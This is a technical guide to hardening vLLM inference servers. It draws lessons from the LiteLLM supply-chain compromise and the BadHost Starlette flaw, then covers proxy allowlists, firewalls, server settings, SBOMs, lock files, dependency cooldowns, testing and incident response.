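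The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens and tried to make the release repository take its source code from a malicious copy. The repository's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the developers had relaxed this requirement so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, which meant the two stolen tokens were enough. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the requirement anyway with the owner's token.

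Trusted publishing worked as designed, since the upload came from the registered workflow. LiteLLM's own process had signed the Docker image, so that signature was genuine too. An attestation could only have confirmed the same origin.

The attacker changed the LiteLLM Docker image itself, so pinning the image's dependencies did not help in this incident. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the incident, lists four affected image tags, including `latest` and `main-stable`. Tags like these move to each new release, so operators who used them could receive the malicious image without choosing a new version. Operators who had pinned an earlier version kept the clean image.

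The package was available on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes, and the Docker images were available for longer. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials could access. No organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach by 26 October.

Comparing the package with its public source would have revealed both attacks. Singh (2026) did this for the October release by comparing file hashes in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*. One extra line in a build file had added a folder of malicious startup files to the package, and no public commit contained that line. Four other files also differed from the public source, but legitimate LiteLLM releases have the same differences. The release also matched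 a later commit than the one its version tag pointed to. An automatic check that rejected every mismatch would therefore also block genuine LiteLLM releases until the developers made each package match its tag exactly.

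## What operators can do

Suppose a company runs Qwen3-VL, a model that can read images, for its legal, support and engineering teams. vLLM splits the model across two GPU machines with Ray, and the teams' applications send it questions and screenshots. Nobody outside the company needs access. Even so, OSTIF treats an internal service as probably exposed to BadHost if ordinary workstations can reach it, because anyone who breaks into one of them can then reach the service.

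Operators should start with the network, where a few rules also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. The server's settings come next, then its packages.

### A proxy in front

The company puts nginx on a separate machine, and the teams connect only to that. nginx rejects malformed Host headers by default, and Red Hat lists HAProxy and Caddy as alternatives that do the same. The main part of the configuration, an allowlist of the kind that vLLM's security guide recommends, could look like this:

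```
proxy_set_header Host llm.example.internal;
proxy_set_header X-Forwarded-Host "";
proxy_buffering off;

location = /v1/chat/completions { proxy_pass http://10.0.0.11:8000/v1/chat/completions; }
location = /v1/models           { proxy_pass http://10.0.0.11:8000/v1/models; }
location /                      { return 404; }
```

Each `location =` line matches one exact path. The last line blocks everything else, including the endpoints that vLLM's API key doesn't protect and any that a later release adds. Each `location =` line also specifies the path to forward, so vLLM receives the path that nginx checked, however the client encoded it.

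nginx can check a separate credential for each team, limit how often each one sends requests, and add vLLM's own key before forwarding. The company can then cut off one team without affecting the others.

The proxy doesn't stop malicious requests to permitted endpoints, such as a chat message with an image crafted as an attack. It also takes some setup, because by default nginx buffers streamed replies, times out after 60 seconds without data from vLLM, and rejects request bodies above 1 MB, which many screenshots exceed. The third line of the configuration fixes only the buffering.

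### A firewall in both directions

The proxy helps only if nobody can go around it, so each GPU machine's firewall accepts very little:

```
from the proxy                      port 8000
from the other GPU machine          any port
from the administrators' machine    port 22, for SSH
from anywhere else                  nothing
```

The second rule could be stricter. vLLM's default ports are 14579 for transferring the KV cache and 29500 for coordinating parallel copies of a model, but PyTorch and Ray open others, and a strict list of allowed ports could easily break at the next upgrade. With the looser rule, an attacker who controls one GPU machine can probably take over the other. Traffic between the machines also remains unencrypted unless the company adds something like IPsec, which encrypts it at the network level and may slow the model down.

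On Linux, Docker's network rules can let traffic to a container bypass a firewall tool such as ufw. Operators should therefore test the firewall from another computer instead of relying on its configuration file.

An inference server needs few outgoing connections, so operators can block most of them, though many companies restrict only incoming ones. In this example, each GPU machine may connect to the other, to an internal file server that holds the teams' images, and to an internal store of models. The firewall blocks all other outgoing connections, including those to the cloud metadata address. This limits server-side request forgery even when two URL parsers disagree about an address, because the firewall checks where the connection actually goes. These rules would also have stopped the malware in LiteLLM from sending stolen credentials directly to the attackers' domain.

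Some data could still get out, for example in the model's replies or in DNS lookups. The main drawback is that someone has to copy each new model into the internal store. If vLLM uses temporary cloud credentials to load its weights, blocking the metadata address will stop them from loading, so a separate job should copy the weights.

### Settings on the server

The company leaves development mode, the profiler, the gRPC port, runtime loading of LoRA adapters and the demonstration tools off. The proxy already blocks the development endpoints, but an attacker on the other GPU machine could call them directly. These are the other settings that matter most:

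```
VLLM_MEDIA_URL_ALLOW_REDIRECTS=0
VLLM_MAX_N_SEQUENCES=64
VLLM_MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS=25000000

--allowed-media-domains files.example.internal
--limit-mm-per-prompt '{"image": 4, "video": 0, "audio": 0}'
```

A value of 0 is the safe choice for redirects, but it turns the image limit off altogether.

| Measure | Stops | Doesn't stop | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media from one internal host only | Downloads from other internal services | Requests for other files on that host | Teams have to upload images there or include them in the request |
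| At most 64 outputs per request | One request that exhausts the memory | Many requests at once | Teams that want more outputs have to split the request |
| Smaller images | Large decompression bombs | Flaws in the image decoder | Teams have to shrink very large scans |
| No video or audio | Attacks on those decoders | Attacks through images | No team can use video or audio |
| Private cache directories | Other users planting code there | Code that runs under vLLM's own account | Other users can't share the cache |
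| A non-root user | Most changes to system files in the container | Theft of prompts and weights | Someone has to adjust file permissions |
| Few credentials on the server | Theft of cloud and registry keys | Theft of prompts and weights | A separate job has to fetch the models |

vLLM's default permits 16,384 outputs per request. With a limit of 64, an attacker needs 256 requests to ask for as many, and the proxy's rate limit can catch that. Lowering the image limit helps in a similar way. At four bytes per pixel, 50 simultaneous images of the largest default size need about 36 GB of memory, while 50 images of 25 million pixels need 5 GB. vLLM's default also lets it download up to 256 MB for a single media file, which is far more than a screenshot needs.

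vLLM's official Docker image for NVIDIA GPUs runs as root by default for backward compatibility, according to the project's Docker guide. The option `--user 2000:0` runs it as a built-in non-root user instead. That user may not be able to read caches mounted under `/root`, so operators should mount them under `/home/vllm` and give only that user write access.

The company can list variables that vLLM should not copy to the Ray workers in a file called `ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`:

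```json
["AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY", "REGISTRY_TOKEN", "VLLM_API_KEY"]
```

It is safer to keep secrets off the machine. In this deployment, a separate job downloads the models, so the server needs no cloud key or Hugging Face token.

The legal team's prompts may be confidential even within the company. A gateway can add a different secret cache salt for each team, but the server then has to process shared instructions three times.

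### Listing what an image contains

vLLM 0.21.0 directly requires 69 packages, but Chainguard's *vllm-openai* page lists 617 in one container image, including the shell bash and a video library called aom. Nobody can keep track of that many by hand. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of a program's components in a format that other programs can read. Here is a shortened entry:

```json
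{
  "name": "starlette",
  "version": "1.0.1",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/starlette@1.0.1",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "7c1e..."}]
}
```

The `purl` field identifies the package in a standard format, so a tool can look it up in a vulnerability database. The SBOM also records which components depend on others, for example that FastAPI depends on Starlette.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with agencies from several other countries, recommends that an SBOM list every component, including transitive dependencies. If an image contains two different copies of a library, the SBOM should list both. It should also state what its author doesn't know, and each new build should have its own SBOM. The guidance isn't legally binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

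An operator that has a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every image can find every listed copy of Starlette in seconds. But the tool that generates the SBOM may miss code that a developer copied by hand or compiled into a larger program, so a library that isn't listed may still be in the image.

An image that was safe when the company built it becomes less safe as researchers find flaws in its contents. Rancher's *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3* describes a signed image whose copy of vLLM has a critical flaw, fixed in version 0.14.1. The image's copies of python-multipart, xgrammar and protobuf also have known flaws with fixes available. The signature proves who made the image but doesn't prove that it is still safe to run. The company therefore rebuilds its image every week, which requires testing on a GPU and copying several gigabytes to each machine.

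### Lock files and an internal mirror

The company builds each image from a lock file, which gives the exact version and hash of every Python package:

```
starlette==1.0.1 \
    --hash=sha256:7c1e...
```

pip then refuses any file that doesn't match. Commands such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` create these files. `pip freeze` does not, as PyPI points out, because it records only names and versions.

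A version number alone doesn't identify a file, because a project can add files to a release after publishing it. If an old release contained only source code, an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious prebuilt wheel, which pip would normally prefer. PyPI now prevents this by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, though it knew of no attack that had used this method (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The rule causes little disruption, since only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a Python 3.14 wheel that late. Newer releases still accept files, so checking hashes is still useful.

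Hashes don't help if the release was already malicious when someone created the lock file. A lock file also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates it. It usually covers only Python packages, so the company should also identify its base image by hash rather than by a tag, which can later point to a different image.

An internal mirror is a server that keeps the company's copies of packages. If the firewall lets build machines reach only the mirror, a developer can't bypass the company's rules with `pip install`. The company can also block a malicious release in one place and see which machines downloaded it. However, a mirror can keep serving a malicious package after PyPI has withdrawn it, so someone has to follow PyPI's warnings and delete such copies. The mirror also needs good protection, because an attacker who controls it can insert malicious code into every build.

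### Finding the flaws that clients can reach

Even a well-maintained image has known flaws. Chainguard's *vllm-openai-fips* lists 16 in a hardened image with vLLM 0.29.0: seven in vLLM, seven in Python and one each in Perl and setuptools. The company can compare four of the vLLM flaws with its own settings:

| Flaw | What an attack needs | Can the teams' applications reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-105757 | A faulty structured-output request | Yes |
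| CVE-2026-105758 | A video for Qwen2-VL or Qwen3-VL | Probably not while video is off |
| CVE-2026-105756 | LMCache's multiprocess mode | No, the company doesn't use LMCache |
| CVE-2026-105752 | A gpt-oss model that uses tools | No, the company runs another model |

Chainguard rates the first three as medium, so the company couldn't tell from the ratings alone that it should start with CVE-2026-105757. This kind of check takes someone who knows the deployment, and it goes out of date when a setting changes. If the support team later asks for video, the company has to look at CVE-2026-105758 again.

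Vendors do some of this work in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) documents, which state whether a flaw affects a particular product. A "not affected" status normally comes with a reason. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release Notes* say the company provides these documents for some of the flaws that scanners find in its vLLM containers.

Red Hat's page on BadHost shows the reasoning behind such statements. OpenShift Lightspeed contains Starlette, but Red Hat rates the impact there as low because the product doesn't use the path to check credentials. Some of Red Hat's images for training models contain Starlette only because another library needs it, and they offer no endpoints. For Satellite, one reason is that all its services are behind reverse proxies, which would stop being true if a customer exposed one directly.

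An operator should therefore read a vendor's statement as a claim about the vendor's own configuration. Image scanners often disagree about which flaws are present, so flaws on reachable endpoints are worth checking by hand.

### When to wait and when to patch

PyPI withdrew the malicious LiteLLM packages within hours in both March and October. Anyone who had waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided them. pip has supported such a delay, often called a cooldown, since version 26.1:

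```
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

`P3D` means three days. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced the same delay for Dependabot, which proposes dependency updates to developers. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the choice on a review of 21 attacks from 2018 to 2026, most of which used releases that were caught quickly.

Many projects wait longer. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay used seven days. That choice may partly reflect a tool's default. Warnings from security checkers prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and *package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that one such checker, zizmor, flags delays under seven days. The same article cites a review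 of ten attacks, eight of which lasted less than a week.

The delay does harm when a new release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about. Starlette's developers released the BadHost fix on 21 May 2026, and X41 published the details the next day:

| Delay | Malicious LiteLLM release in March | Starlette 1.0.1 available |
|---|---|---|
| None | Could install it | 21 May |
| 3 days | Avoids it | 24 May, two days after the details |
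| 7 days | Avoids it | 28 May, six days after the details |

Two days can be too long to wait, since an attacker tried to exploit the LMDeploy flaw on a decoy about 12.5 hours after GitHub published its advisory. SecWest advises operators to assume that attackers needed no time to develop an exploit for BadHost.

The company can treat the two kinds of release differently:

```
ordinary release                            wait 3 days
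fix for a flaw that clients can't reach     wait 3 days
fix for a flaw that clients can reach       review it and install it today
```

Dependabot does part of this automatically, because its security updates skip the delay. Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the delay when the installed version has a published advisory. With pip, the operator has to override the delay by hand with `--uploaded-prior-to=P0D` and the exact version of the fix. In a fresh environment, this also lifts the delay for every other package the command installs, unless a lock file pins their versions. uv can lift the delay for a single package.

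This rule depends on someone labelling the release as a security fix. Starlette 1.0.1 wasn't labelled as one in the changelog, and a tool that relied on GitHub's reviewed advisories would have treated it as an ordinary release for two weeks. With the three-day limit, the company could still have installed it on 24 May, which is a good reason not to wait much longer than three days.

An attacker could also abuse the exception by taking over a maintainer's account and publishing a malicious release with a false advisory that urges everyone to upgrade at once. Even a genuine fix may arrive with hundreds of unrelated changes, as vLLM's releases do. The review should therefore compare the new package with both the old one and its own public source code. If the fix is small, the company can apply it to the installed version. The company has time to do this properly if its proxy already blocks the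 attack, as nginx does for BadHost.

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects on moral grounds that cooldowns work only because other people install a release first and get hacked. It proposes that package repositories hold back every new release themselves, as Debian does before a package enters its testing distribution. The LiteLLM attack in March supports the objection, because FutureSearch noticed it after the malware crashed a machine. The Telnyx attack three days later is evidence against it, because PyPI's trusted reporters flagged the package, which triggered an automatic quarantine. A delay at PyPI would protect more people than separate settings at thousands of companies, but until PyPI introduces one, companies have little reason not to set their own.

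Cooldowns don't catch malicious code that stays hidden for months, and they don't help companies that never upgrade. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined packages in Maven, a repository for Java software. The median delay before projects adopted a security release was 110.6 days where there was no sign of Dependabot, and 10.4 days where developers had set up its regular version updates. More careful teams may be more likely to use Dependabot, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A three-day cooldown is short compared with a delay of several months.

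### Testing the server and reading its logs

The company should try the attacks it expects its defences to stop, from each place where an attacker might be:

| From | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A laptop | Call `/invocations` through the proxy | Error 404 |
| A laptop | Connect to port 8000 on a GPU machine | No connection |
| A laptop | Send a malformed Host header | Error 400 |
| A team's application | Send an image address on another host | vLLM refuses it |
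| A GPU machine | Connect to the metadata address | No connection |

The scanner at badhost.org can't reach an internal server, but X41 also publishes one that the company can run itself. These tests take a few minutes and can run automatically after every change, but they show only that known attacks fail.

SecWest lists signs of BadHost to look for in old logs. One is a Host header containing `/`, `?`, `#`, `\` or `@`, which legitimate clients don't send. Another is a request where the application recorded one path but the router ran the function for a different one. The standard log formats of nginx and uvicorn leave out the Host header, so the company can check for the first sign only if it added the header to the nginx log format before the attack. Uvicorn's logs wouldn't show the original header, because the configuration above replaces it before vLLM receives it. A malformed header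 with error 400 shows that someone tried the attack, and one with status 200 needs immediate investigation.

The firewall's record of blocked outgoing connections may be even more useful, because it can reveal an attack whichever flaw the attacker used. If a server should contact only three other machines, an attempt to reach a fourth is suspicious.

### After a break-in

If an attacker gets in, the company should disconnect both GPU machines, keep a copy of their disks and logs for investigation, and revoke every credential that either machine held. Deleting a leaked key from a file is not enough, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed.

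New credentials should go only onto clean machines, or the attacker may steal those too. vLLM's Docker guide suggests keeping compiled code in a separate storage volume so that new containers start faster, but malicious code in that volume could survive when the container is replaced. The company should delete the volume and let vLLM compile the code again. If the cause was a malicious package, the SBOMs show which images contained it. The teams also need to know that the attacker may have read their prompts.

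### Paying for upstream work

Unlike the measures above, which protect one company, a fix in Starlette or PyPI protects everyone who uses it. Alpha-Omega, which funded the vLLM audit, also supports the work of the two security specialists at the Python Software Foundation who introduced PyPI's 14-day rule. In mid-2026, OSTIF and Alpha-Omega hired an expert to improve how important projects build and release their software, according to Woeste.

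Funding maintainers can be inexpensive. At $100 an hour, the 136 hours that Trylesinski logged on Starlette, uvicorn and python-multipart in 2024 would have cost $13,600, less than the price of many data-centre GPUs. The real total was probably higher. OSTIF asks companies to sponsor Trylesinski directly, and the Python Software Foundation also accepts sponsors.

A donation won't fix a particular flaw by a particular date, and competitors benefit from it as much as the donor does. A company that wants a quicker return can lend an engineer's time instead. If the engineer writes a tested fix for a flaw in the company's own server, the company also avoids maintaining a private patch.
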